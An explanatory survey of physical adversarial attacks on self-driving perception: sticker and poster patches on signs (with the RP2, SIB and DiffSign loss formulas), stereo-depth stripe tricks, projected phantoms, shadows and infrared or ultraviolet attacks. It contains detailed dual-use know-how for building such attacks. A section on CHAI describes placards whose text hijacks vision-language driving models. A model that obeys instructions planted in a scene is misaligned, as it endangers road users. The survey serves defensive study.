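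The camera mattered far more than the radar. The strongest Gaussian blur, which softens the whole image uniformly, lowered the detection score of both object detectors by about 25%, while deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it by less than 3%. For one of the distance models, the same blur multiplied the average error by five, while deleting the radar points raised it by less than 3%.

The 25% may understate the importance of cameras, because Zhou and colleagues blurred only the front camera and nuScenes cars carry six. Each detector's score levelled off at almost the same value under most of the strong distortions, perhaps because the front camera had stopped contributing while the other five worked normally. This explanation is a guess and does not come from the paper.

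Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the design of the models. The object detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. A radar echo from something the camera missed may therefore never reach the final decision, so the radar does not count as an independent check in the earlier arithmetic. A car that merges sensor data this way can get little protection from carrying three kinds of sensor.

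LiDAR or radar could play a limited role in sign recognition. Either could expose a hiding attack by detecting a panel at the roadside, but only if the software keeps that detection when the camera reports no sign.

### A distance error that another sensor can catch

Striped patterns give a clear example of a camera error that is correctable in principle. Some vehicles estimate distance with a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras mounted side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. This shift, the disparity, is larger for nearby objects:

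distance = focal length × spacing between the cameras ÷ disparity

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) used a camera spacing of 0.3 metres as typical of driving systems. With that spacing and a focal length of, say, 2,000 pixels, the rear of a car 20 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If the car has vertical stripes that repeat every 10 cm, they repeat every 10 pixels at that distance. Each stripe looks like its neighbours, so the software finds equally good matches at shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels, which correspond to distances of 30, 20 and 15 metres. If it picks 40 pixels, it will place the car 5 metres too close, and the vehicle may brake for no reason.

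The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system registered part of the vehicle as near enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. Rampazzi points out that an ordinary fence can have the same effect without any attacker. The team has developed software changes that recognise repeated patterns and avoid matching them incorrectly.

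The announcement gives no success rates. Earlier papers had studied related weaknesses, although the announcement calls the vulnerability "previously overlooked". *DoubleStar* had used weaknesses in stereo matching, together with lens flare, to inject the depth of obstacles that weren't there. *DepthVanish* (2025) had studied repeated textures and found that stripes alone are not always enough. A small patch with a plain repeating pattern produced an estimate of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres. Spacing the repeated elements at regular intervals in a grid made the attack much stronger, and *DepthVanish* reports that it also worked on a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense.

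LiDAR measures the same distance without matching any patterns. Its pulse takes about 133 nanoseconds to reach a car 20 metres away and return, and would take 100 nanoseconds if the car were at 15 metres. Stripes don't change the travel time. Radar offers a similar check. The Florida announcement doesn't describe a test with either sensor. The correct distance is still available to measure, but the results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that a car may follow its camera even when it has an accurate ranging sensor.

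The same is true of other camera-based distance attacks. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zheng, 2024) reports that printed textures on model vehicles caused errors of more than 10 metres in software that estimates distance from one camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that makes an object blend into its background in stereo depth estimates, so the driving software misses it.

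Adding a second camera helps less than adding a different kind of sensor, because both cameras photograph an attack that is in the scene, such as stripes. A second camera would also record an adversarial patch on a stop sign, from a few centimetres to one side.

### What else exposes signs

Sign recognition depends on the camera, and signs are also easy to tamper with because they stand beside public roads, mostly unwatched, where anyone can walk up to one at night. A sign with a few stickers on it obstructs nobody and could stay up for weeks, whereas Cao's altered cone has to lie in a traffic lane, where somebody will probably hit, move or report it before long.

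Signs also stay in place, so an attacker can photograph one from points along the approach, compute a patch for those views, and come back to adjust it if it fails. Every car in that lane films the sign from nearly the same series of angles. A pattern on a moving vehicle, by contrast, has to work from wherever the victim's car is.

Standard sign designs help both the attacker and the recogniser. An attacker can make an accurate copy at home, practise on it, and reuse a successful patch on other signs of the same type. But stop signs are also easier to recognise than pedestrians, who vary endlessly in clothing, posture and what they carry. Because stop signs hardly vary, engineers can collect or generate plenty of training pictures. Stop signs also convey their meaning through shape, colour and text, and a recogniser that checked all three separately would be harder to fool. Speed limit signs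 differ only in their numbers, so checking shape and colour would not help to tell one limit from another. Standardisation therefore probably helps more against dirt, shade and bad weather than against somebody who has studied the design.

The hardest weakness to fix is that a misread sign has few physical consequences that would reveal the mistake. A car that overlooks a pedestrian keeps receiving evidence of the person as it gets closer, because the lidar returns more points and the radar echo strengthens. If the car instead reads a 25 mph limit as 45, it drives faster and its sensors detect nothing unusual. Slower traffic around it might hint at the error, but traffic is slow for many reasons. If the car misses a stop sign, cross traffic may reveal the error, though perhaps too late, and a quiet road may have no cross traffic.

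This probably makes the errors harder for manufacturers to find as well. Hard braking or a collision leaves a record that engineers can trace back to a missed obstacle, but a few minutes at the wrong speed leave no comparable record unless the driver steps in.

Traffic lights share enough of these problems that signs aren't unique. LiDAR can detect the housing of a light but not which lamp is lit, so the car again relies on its cameras. Khan and colleagues name traffic light recognition as a target for attackers, but their overview of attacked modules doesn't list it separately. Maps help less with lights than with permanent signs, because a map can store a speed limit but not a light's current colour. A road authority could broadcast the colour by radio, but a car can't rely on that at every junction.

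Still, traffic lights are harder to tamper with than signs. They often hang above the road and emit their own light, and a sticker that covers a lamp also hides it from human drivers, who are likely to complain. Red is at the top in the usual vertical arrangement, so the position of the lit lamp also indicates its colour. Because the light keeps changing, an attacker who wants a car to run a red has to cause the error during the red phase, while an attack on a speed limit sign can work at any time of day.

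## How printed and altered signs deceive the recogniser

In nearly all published attacks, the attacker uses a computer to design the pattern printed on the sign. The program adjusts the pattern until the recogniser makes the error the attacker chose.

### The calculation behind a patch

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, so a computer can calculate how its output would change if one pixel of the picture became slightly brighter. Engineers use the same kind of calculation to train the network. They define a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong, and adjust the network's learned numbers to reduce it. An attacker adjusts the picture instead. To make the network classify a stop sign as "speed limit 45", the attacker defines a loss that is small when the output is "speed limit 45", then shifts each pixel slightly in whichever direction reduces that loss.

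A pattern computed for one photograph often fails on the next, because the sign looks different from a few metres closer or under a cloud. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tackled this with a method called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It searches for the pattern δ that minimises

E[ J( f( x + T(M·δ) ), y ) ] + λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS

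The first term produces the deception. Here x is a picture of the sign, f is the recogniser, y is the label the attacker wants, and J is the loss. E is the average over many pictures taken from different distances and angles and in different light, a method called expectation over transformation. A pattern that works in only one picture gets a poor average, so the search selects patterns that work fairly well in all of them. T moves, turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in each picture, as if it were a sticker on the sign. Later attacks on detectors also paste the sign into different backgrounds.

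M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the picture. Multiplying the pattern by M removes it wherever M is zero. The mask confines the pattern to the sign, because an attacker cannot change the background, and can also give the pattern the outline of ordinary graffiti. To place the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The changes gathered where the recogniser was most vulnerable, and they then ran a second search to compute stickers for those areas.

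The other two terms keep the pattern practical. ‖M·δ‖ measures the overall size of the change, and λ sets how much weight subtlety gets against effectiveness. NPS is the non-printability score:

NPS = Σ (over colours in the pattern) Π (over printable colours) |difference between the two|

If a colour in the pattern exactly matches one the printer can produce, one of the differences is zero, so the product is zero and the colour adds no penalty. A colour far from every printable colour adds a large penalty.

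Many later attacks also include a smoothness term, usually total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so speckled patterns score higher than large, even patches. A camera 20 metres away blends fine specks into their average colour, so an attack that depends on them fails. These restrictions are a major reason physical patches are easy to see, while changes to a digital image can be nearly invisible.

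### From altered labels to missing signs

RP2 began as an attack that altered signs to fool classifiers. A classifier gives one label to a picture already cropped to the sign, so it doesn't need to find the sign as a detector does. Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers. One distinguished 17 types of American sign and labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. The other was trained on a German collection to which the researchers had added American stop signs.

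In one study, researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, starting about 76 metres away. A classifier trained on American signs classified it as "speed limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled frames, and the same kind of attack succeeded against a second classifier in 87.5% of frames. A printed poster covering the whole sign succeeded in every frame. The wrong label sometimes won by only a small margin. In a stationary test from about 1.5 metres, at an angle of 15 degrees, the first classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.39 and "stop" 0.30.

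The researchers had cropped each picture by hand to match the pictures used to compute the stickers. When they cropped at random but kept most of the sign in view, one classifier gave the intended wrong label to an average of 70% of the pictures, and the other to 60%. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN. A detector has to draw its own rectangle around the sign and cannot place it very precisely, so a pattern has to work despite many small shifts and changes of scale.

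The "currently" in that title was wise. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 into a hiding attack on YOLO v2. This detector divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five rectangles for each, 1,805 in all. If even one of them keeps a high enough score for "stop sign", the attack fails. The new loss was therefore the highest stop sign probability in the whole picture:

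J = max (over all 1,805 rectangles) P(stop sign)

The search lowers the highest score until another rectangle scores higher, then starts lowering that rectangle's score. The researchers also varied the sign's size, position and perspective, because a sign moves from one grid cell to another as the car approaches.

YOLO v2 missed the stop sign in 72.5% of outdoor frames with a full poster on the sign and 63.5% with two stickers. In the laboratory, it missed the sign in about 85% of frames with either. These tests covered distances of up to 30 feet (9 metres), which a car at 25 mph travels in 0.8 seconds. Eykholt and colleagues left tests from moving vehicles to future work.

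In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) extended the range to distances of 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees on either side. Their method, which other researchers call SIB, covers both hiding and appearing attacks, and its targets were YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN.

For the hiding attack, they changed what the loss measures. A detector processes a picture in many layers. Early layers respond to features such as edges and colours, and later ones combine these into objects. SIB compares the middle of the network's calculation for a clean sign with the same stage for the altered sign, and rewards a large difference:

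loss = α × (confidence that an object is present) + β × (probability of "stop sign") + c ÷ (difference in hidden features)

The last term becomes small when the hidden features differ greatly. The idea is that an error introduced early is harder for later layers to undo when the light or angle changes. Zhao and colleagues credit this term with a 7% gain in distance and angle. They also collected realistic street backgrounds from the internet, because detectors learn signs together with their usual surroundings.

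The appearing attack in "Seeing isn't Believing" (SIB) nests two patterns in a single print, one computed for long range and one for short range. Outdoors, the SIB attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against YOLO v3 and 78% against Faster R-CNN.

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia et al., 2022) targets YOLO v5, a newer detector. Its method, FTE, simulates the blur and low resolution of a car's camera during the search. It also filters the detector's candidate rectangles so that the calculation uses only those around the target. Like SIB, FTE can make the detector miss a sign or detect one that isn't there.

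### Why distance is hard

A sign's apparent size depends on how far away it is. In a simple camera model,

s = fL ÷ D

where s is the sign's size in the picture in pixels, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, L is the sign's real size and D is the distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 0.75-metre sign is 50 pixels wide at 30 metres, 100 at 15 metres and 200 at 7.5 metres.

The sign therefore appears small for much longer than it appears large. The car travels 15 metres while the sign grows from 50 to 100 pixels, but only 7.5 metres while it grows from 100 to 200. At 25 mph and 20 pictures a second, the camera takes about 27 pictures in the smaller range and 13 in the larger.

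Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, derived the general rule. If a car starts at distance D₀ and drives at a constant speed v while its camera takes η pictures a second, the number of pictures taken by the time the sign reaches size s is

F = (D₀ − fL ÷ s) × η ÷ v

The rate at which pictures accumulate as s grows is the derivative:

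dF/ds = ηfL ÷ (v s²)

The frequency of each size is thus proportional to 1/s². A sign appears at around 50 pixels four times as often as at around 100, and sixteen times as often as at around 200. Earlier attacks instead gave every size the same chance during the search. Of the practice pictures between 50 and 200 pixels, only a third were therefore between 50 and 100, compared with two thirds of the pictures a real car takes in the same range.

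Wang and colleagues also tested the older attacks over a more realistic approach to the sign. They printed full-size altered stop signs, placed them beside a road, and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4. They had to rebuild RP2 and FTE because the original code was not available. Their version of RP2 reached 61.0% under the original conditions, close to the published 63.5%. Over the longer approach, RP2 averaged a 71.2% success rate on YOLO v2, and FTE averaged 41.0% on YOLO v5.

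These averages need some care. The table shows how often each detector found the sign with and without the attack.

| Distance | YOLO v2, clean sign | YOLO v2, RP2 | YOLO v5, clean sign | YOLO v5, FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
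| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign beyond 20 metres, yet every miss at that distance counts as a success for RP2. If only the four nearer ranges are included, the average success rate falls from 71.2% to about 35%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The 71.2% figure therefore reflects YOLO v2's difficulty in detecting distant signs more than the effect of the stickers.

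FTE had a real effect mainly between 25 and 40 metres. At that range the sign covers few pixels and the detector's confidence is already low, so a small disturbance can push its score below the threshold. At closer range the sign is large and clear, and the pattern has little effect. None of these older attacks made a simulated car run the stop sign.

Computing one pattern for every distance doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate simulation, Wang and colleagues computed one RP2 pattern for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide and another for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide. The wide-range pattern hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 metres, but in at most 6.1% of frames between 5 and 20 metres. The narrow-range pattern hid it in only 6.7% of frames at 4 to 5 metres, but in 68.3% at 10 to 15 metres and 81.1% at 15 to 20 metres.

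The researchers then rebuilt the attacks with two changes. They sampled sign sizes s in proportion to 1/s² and restricted the search to distances at which missing the sign would still affect braking. Although the 1/s² rule is correct, applying it alone raised average success by no more than 3 percentage points, so it explains little of the older attacks' weakness. The two changes together raised the success rate of RP2 from 71.2% to 87.8%, and that of FTE on YOLO v5 from 41.0% to 62.3%.

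The improved FTE pattern hid the sign in 93.4% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but in only 4.3% at 10 to 15 metres. Adding a smoothness term raised the rate at 10 to 15 metres to 42.1% but cut the rate at 20 to 25 metres to 23.8%. A printed sign shows the same pattern throughout the vehicle's approach, and a change that improves the attack at one distance often weakens it at another.

### Fake signs that look like street art

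The older patterns also look strange. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) reports a survey of 121 people in which only 12% thought an SIB pattern was likely to appear in daily life, and 14% thought so of an FTE pattern. The paper's own method, DiffSign, is an appearing attack that uses a text-to-image model, which turns random noise, step by step, into a picture that matches a written description.

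The attacker might ask for a stop sign with a ghost painted on it. The software pastes the resulting picture into a street scene, runs YOLO v5 on it, and calculates two losses. For the detection loss, it takes the candidate rectangles that best overlap the fake and averages

max(0, threshold − score for "stop sign")²

This loss is zero once the score passes the threshold, so the search does not push the detector's certainty higher than necessary. The similarity loss uses CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture fits a text. DiffSign compares the picture with only the unusual part of the description, here the ghost. This makes the image model less likely to simply write "STOP", which would make the fake obvious to people.

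Older methods adjust each pixel separately. DiffSign adjusts the noise that an image model turns into a picture, along with one of the model's internal text settings. The result stays close to the pictures the model normally produces, with broad shapes and even colours instead of speckle. This probably helps it keep working when printed and seen from a distance. DiffSign's computation took 27 minutes, compared with 47 for SIB and 63 for FTE.

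Ma and colleagues printed the fakes as 60 cm posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at various angles and in different light. YOLO models reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall. For a fake 5 km/h speed limit, the rate was 97.7% in sunshine and 96.6% at night. The rate for the fake stop sign fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night, mostly because the attack failed at longer distances.

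DiffSign needs more than a red octagon to make the detector see a stop sign, and its computed details matter a great deal. When the researchers removed the detection loss, success in digital tests fell to 0.9%. The rectangle filter, which DiffSign shares with FTE, was also important, and success without it was 19.2%.

A further test compared what people and detectors rely on. The researchers generated fake stop signs without the word "STOP" and others without the octagonal shape, the red colour or the usual pattern. Only 19% of people recognised the fakes without the word as stop signs, while the detector recognised them 82% of the time. Removing the shape reduced the detector's rate to 62%. They made only three fakes of each kind, so the percentages are not very reliable, but the difference is large. People mainly read the sign, while the detector responds more to its form and colour, which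 an attacker can exploit.

DiffSign's fake signs are less conspicuous than earlier ones, but most people still found them odd. In the survey, about 21% of people thought a DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign, the same share as for SIB, and only 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life. This oddness may not matter much on a wall covered in murals.

### Patterns around the edge

In *The Outline of Deception* (December 2025), Ji, Hu and colleagues tried to make an altering attack less noticeable. Drivers look at the number or symbol in the middle of a sign, so the method leaves that area alone and puts the pattern in a thin ring around the border. The ring covers less than a tenth of the picture on average.

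A program first traces the sign's outline to create the ring-shaped mask. A second network then generates the pattern. It is trained on the same principle as RP2, averaging over random changes in rotation, size, brightness and contrast. Extra terms in the training make the ring match the sign's colour and texture. Training ignores texture until the colours nearly match, because people don't notice a texture mismatch next to a glaring colour mismatch.

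On digital images, the pattern made four classifiers give a wrong answer 80% to 92% of the time. For the physical test, the researchers printed the signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, and cropped the photographs before classifying them. The classifier used to compute the patterns was wrong on 78.3% of these photographs.

The test provides little evidence about how the attack would work on a moving car. If the printed sign filled the width of the page, photographing it from 1.5 metres gives the same apparent size as a 0.75-metre sign about 5 metres away. Success also fell with distance, which is unsurprising because the ring's width is only 4% of the picture, or about two pixels on a 50-pixel sign. The researchers also did not test a detector, which would have to find the sign without help. The first RP2 stickers failed at that step in 2017.

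Colour matching also has a limit. Ji and colleagues allow an average colour difference of 12 on a standard scale, and their guide to that scale classes differences from 10 to 49 as clearly noticeable. A driver may well overlook the ring at speed, but a road inspector standing next to the sign would probably notice it.

*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) searches for an arrangement of one or two plain black or white stickers that works on many different signs. Some attackers may prefer this much cruder method because they don't have to compute a new pattern for each type of sign.

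### Why a pattern works on another model

All the searches described so far need access to a network's weights, so an attacker targeting a production car has to develop the attack on a surrogate network and transfer it to the car's.

The mathematics partly explains why this can work. For each pixel, the attacker can calculate how much the surrogate's loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The list of these values is the gradient, g₁. The attacker changes the picture by a small step ε in the opposite direction. If the gradient of the unknown model is g₂, its loss changes by approximately

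−ε (g₁ · g₂)

The dot product g₁ · g₂ multiplies the two lists pixel by pixel and adds up the results. It is positive when both models respond similarly to the same changes, and the step then lowers both losses. If their responses are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the attack has little effect on the second model. Computing a pattern on several surrogates at once helps because the search then favours changes that work on all of them.

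A pattern that imitates or disrupts a cue both models have learned, such as the red octagon, has a good chance of fooling both. But a long search can also find quirks in one model's learned numbers that may not exist in another's. This is a form of overfitting, like memorising the answers to one exam paper.

Published transfer rates vary enormously. The table brings together results from Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, Ma and colleagues and Ji and colleagues.

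| Pattern | Computed on | Success on that model | Success on other models | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign poster (2018), hiding | YOLO v2 | 72.5% | 40.2% on Faster R-CNN | Printed, outdoors |
| SIB, original report | YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN | Over 60% and 78% | Up to 72% on three detectors | Printed, outdoors |
| SIB, retested in 2025, appearing | YOLO v3 | 98.6% | 0.5% to 20.4% on seven detectors | Digital pictures |
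| DiffSign, appearing | YOLO v5 | 82.2% | 42.0% to 100% on seven detectors | Digital pictures |
| Edge patches, altering | A classifier for traffic signs | 78.3% | 43.3% to 51.7% on three classifiers | A4 prints, up to 1.5 m |

The two SIB rows are hard to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues tested transfer to SSD, R-FCN and Mask R-CNN and reported success rates of up to 72% outdoors. In the later digital test, SIB succeeded 1.8% of the time on SSD and 6.7% on Mask R-CNN. The figures don't strictly contradict each other, because 72% was the best result and the two teams used different pictures and probably different versions of the detectors. But the later result suggests that the original rates depended heavily on the conditions.

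Wang and colleagues printed the stop sign pattern that Zhao's team had computed for Faster R-CNN and tested it on another Faster R-CNN model with the same design but different learned weights. The pattern hid the sign in an average of 5.2% of frames, all taken from more than 40 metres away. Since a pattern can fail on a retrained version of the same detector, success on a research model is weak evidence that it would work on the unknown software in a car.

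DiffSign looks much stronger. In outdoor tests on a sunny day, with the camera directly facing the poster, the fake stop sign fooled YOLO v11, a recent one-stage detector, in 81% of frames and DETR, which has a rather different design, in 99%. DETR's rate was only 42% in the digital test, which used random sizes and rotations. This gap suggests that the outdoor conditions were favourable. The paper also reports success on two production cars.

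DiffSign's pictures may transfer better because they contain broad features that many detectors use, whereas SIB's pixel patterns exploit details of a single model. The tests on shape and colour fit this explanation, but Ma and colleagues say the reasons for the transfer are still poorly understood.

A network's design also seems to affect whether an attack transfers to it. In digital tests by Ji and colleagues, edge patterns transferred fairly well among three general-purpose image networks, with success rates of up to 74%, but did poorly on a smaller network designed for traffic signs. Patterns computed on the smaller network transferred better to the general-purpose ones, so the researchers chose those patterns for printing. An attacker who doesn't know which network a car uses can't count on a pattern transferring to it.

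### Signs that give instructions

A patch changes the label a recogniser gives a sign. Some experimental driving systems are open to a different attack because they can read sentences. These systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes pictures and text as input and produces text. Researchers can give the model a camera picture, ask what the car should do next, and pass its answer to the planner. They hope it can handle unusual scenes that no list of sign classes covers, such as a handwritten notice at a flooded road.

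The model converts the picture and the researchers' question into the same kind of internal representation. If the picture contains the words "turn left", the model may treat them as part of its instructions, even when they are on a placard with no legal force. The attacker does not need to disguise the words as noise, and a passer-by can read them.

*CHAI* (Burbano et al., 2026) developed this into a systematic method. Its software searches for wordings that influence the target model and uses the effective ones to guide another model that writes the sign's text. The researchers then place the sign in the scene and check whether the target model's answer follows it. On DriveLM, a research system that answers questions about driving scenes, the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time. The researchers also tried it on drone tasks and on a miniature robotic car.

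This success rate counts how often a model gave the answer the attacker wanted, so it is not comparable with the per-frame rates for patches. Such an answer also would not necessarily make a car brake. A full-size car would normally have other software to check a proposed manoeuvre against lanes, obstacles and traffic rules, and tests on a small robot at low speed don't show whether those checks would work. Burbano and colleagues did not test a production car, so their result mainly concerns a design that car makers might adopt more widely.

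Telling the model to ignore all text in the picture would stop the attack, but the car would then also ignore signs such as "road closed" and "no right turn on red". The model must distinguish words that traffic must obey from other words, and that depends on who put up the sign, which the camera cannot record.

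## Attacks that use light

A sticker changes how a sign reflects light. An attacker can produce much the same picture by leaving the sign alone and changing the light that falls on it, because the camera records only the product of the two. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, give the brightness of a pixel in row v of the camera sensor, for one colour, as

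I(v) = ρ r ∫ (α + β f(t)) dt

where the integral runs over the time during which that row collects light. Here r is the reflectance of the surface, α is the ambient light, β is the attacker's lamp at full strength and ρ is the sensor's gain. The function f(t) lies between 0 and 1 and describes how bright the lamp is at each moment.

Most light attacks change one part of this formula. A projector adds the β term, while a piece of cardboard between the sun and the sign lowers α on part of the sign. An infrared lamp adds light that the camera may record but people can't see. A flickering lamp makes f(t) vary so quickly that different rows of the sensor record different colours, and a pulsed lamp disrupts cameras that merge exposures of different lengths. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper on defences, sorts light attacks by appearance, into infrared spots, laser lines, artificial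 shadows and projected graffiti, but the mechanism is a better guide to when an attack will fail.

### Phantom signs

The simplest light attack needs no computed pattern. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed ordinary pictures of signs and obstacles, which they call phantoms, to commercial driver-assistance systems for a fraction of a second. They tested the Mobileye 630, an add-on unit that warns the driver but doesn't control the car, and a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's computer. Both systems treated the flat images as real.

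Nassi and colleagues report on their project page that, in one test, a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road when a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard. An earlier *Phantom of the ADAS* paper (2020) also reports that driver-assistance systems steered into the oncoming lane and issued notifications about fake signs.

Sources differ on how long a phantom must appear. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye. Both Tesla figures could be right if the shorter phantom worked at least once and the longer one worked reliably. At 20 frames a second, 0.42 seconds is about eight frames and 0.125 seconds is two or three. A car that waited for five matching frames would therefore ignore the shorter phantom but still react to the longer one.

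An attacker can also mount the projector on a drone. *MobilBye* (2019) describes a drone that projected a speed limit sign while a Renault Captur with a Mobileye 630 PRO drove through a town. The Mobileye displayed 90 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h.

The researchers also projected signs with unusual speed limits. The unit ignored 27 and 43, read 69 as 60 and 88 as 80, and read both 180 and 190 as 110. It apparently matched signs to a fixed list of plausible limits. Such a list blocks implausible values, but it doesn't block 90, an ordinary limit that was wrong for that street.

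### Patterns projected onto a real sign

A projector can also hide a sign that is there. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) computed a pattern much as they would for a printed patch and projected it onto a real stop sign. A sticker on a red sign can be black or white, but a projector can only add light, so most colours projected onto red come out as some shade of red. The researchers therefore projected 27 colours onto the sign, recorded how each one appeared on camera, and trained a small network to predict the result for any other colour. They then limited the pattern to colours that the projector could produce on that surface.

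They filmed the sign indoors from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side. The table shows how often each research model missed the sign. Lux measures the light that falls on a surface, and a typical office has about 500 lux.

| Ambient light | YOLO v3 | Mask R-CNN | Classifier for German signs | Classifier for American signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
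| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

The attack weakens in brighter surroundings because the projector adds proportionally less light to the sign. The projector put about 800 lux of white light on the sign, nearly seven times the ambient light in the darkest test but only 1.3 times in the brightest. On a sunny day, which Lovisotto and colleagues put at about 18,000 lux, the same projector would add about 4%. Matching the ratio in the darkest test would then take around 120,000 lux, or 150 times as much light as the projector produced.

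For the outdoor test, the researchers drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h on a private road shortly before sunset, with the headlights on and the ambient light again at about 120 lux. Between 18 and 7 metres from the sign, both classifiers failed in every frame and the two detectors missed the sign in more than 77% of frames. The researchers did not test full-beam headlights, which they expected to spoil the pattern.

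The patterns also transferred to Google's image recognition service, a commercial system, though not one in a car. At 120 lux, the patterns computed on the two detectors hid the stop sign from the service in every frame tested. At 600 lux, no pattern hid it in more than 24% of frames. These tests used only frames from within 6 metres, because the service missed most stop signs beyond that distance even without an attack.

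### Shadows

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, used shadows instead of added light. They measured photographs of real shadows and found that a shadow leaves, on average, 43% of a surface's lightness and hardly changes its colour, so they simulated a shadow by multiplying the lightness inside a triangle by 0.43. The attack searches for positions for the triangle's three corners, using only the classifier's confidence scores. A successful attack took an average of 91 queries on a classifier for American signs and 127 on one for German signs.

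In digital images, the shadows caused a wrong answer 98.2% of the time for the American signs and 90.5% for the German ones. Fainter shadows, which left 70% of the lightness, still worked on 73% of the American signs and 67% of the German ones.

In an outdoor test, the researchers shaded a 25 mph sign with a piece of cardboard and moved a camera towards it. The classifier was wrong in all 220 frames and classified the sign as 35 mph in 96% of them. The test used one video of one sign, and the researchers marked the sign's position by hand in every frame, so it didn't involve a detector. The method also doesn't let the attacker choose in advance which wrong label the classifier will give.

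The shadow attack needs one strong light source. Cloud weakens the shadow, and light from several lamps fills it in. The sun also moves, so the shadow of a board fixed one metre in front of a sign drifts by at least 4 mm a minute. In a simulation with eight German speed limit signs, an attack timed for 8:30 a.m. lasted between dozens of seconds and several minutes. One "30" sign was classified as "80" for two minutes, then as "20" for 45 seconds, and then as "30" again. Zhong and colleagues consider the short duration an advantage, because the board could cause misreadings at rush hour and look harmless for the rest of the day.

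Branches and lamp posts also cast shadows on signs, so developers have good reason to train classifiers on shadowed signs even if no one attacks them. When Zhong and colleagues retrained the classifiers with random shadows, the attack's success rate fell to 59% on the American signs and 74% on the German ones.

### Light that only the camera records

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see, and record it as purple or magenta. According to Guo and colleagues, Sato and colleagues used this effect in a 2024 attack by shining an infrared laser on part of a sign, which made a purple patch appear in the camera's image. The attack works only on cameras without an infrared filter.

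Later versions are cheaper or more flexible. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) replaced the laser with an ordinary infrared torch that shines through a printed transparent film. The equipment costs less than $50 and takes a few tens of seconds to set up. The attacker can choose which wrong label the system gives the sign, and the team reports a higher success rate than earlier work in bright light and at various distances and angles.

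In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used a persistence-of-vision display, a moving row of lamps that forms a picture by flashing in time with its motion. The attacker can switch the display on remotely and change the picture. The team reports high success against 12 models at up to 20 metres, using two different signs.

An infrared filter in front of the sensor should stop all of these attacks, and Kühr and colleagues recommend one. The danger therefore depends mostly on how many production cars lack this filter, which tests on these research models don't measure. Kühr and colleagues also built a prototype of their display in visible colours, which would get past the filter, but drivers could see it.

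### Patches that wait for a light

Some attacks combine a patch with a lamp. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) painted a pattern onto a sign in fluorescent ink, which is invisible under normal light. When the attacker shines ultraviolet light on it, the ink glows and the recogniser misreads the sign. The attack succeeded 98.31% of the time in low light. An infrared filter wouldn't help, because the glow is visible light. The attacker has to reach the sign once to paint it, but can then wait to target a particular car.

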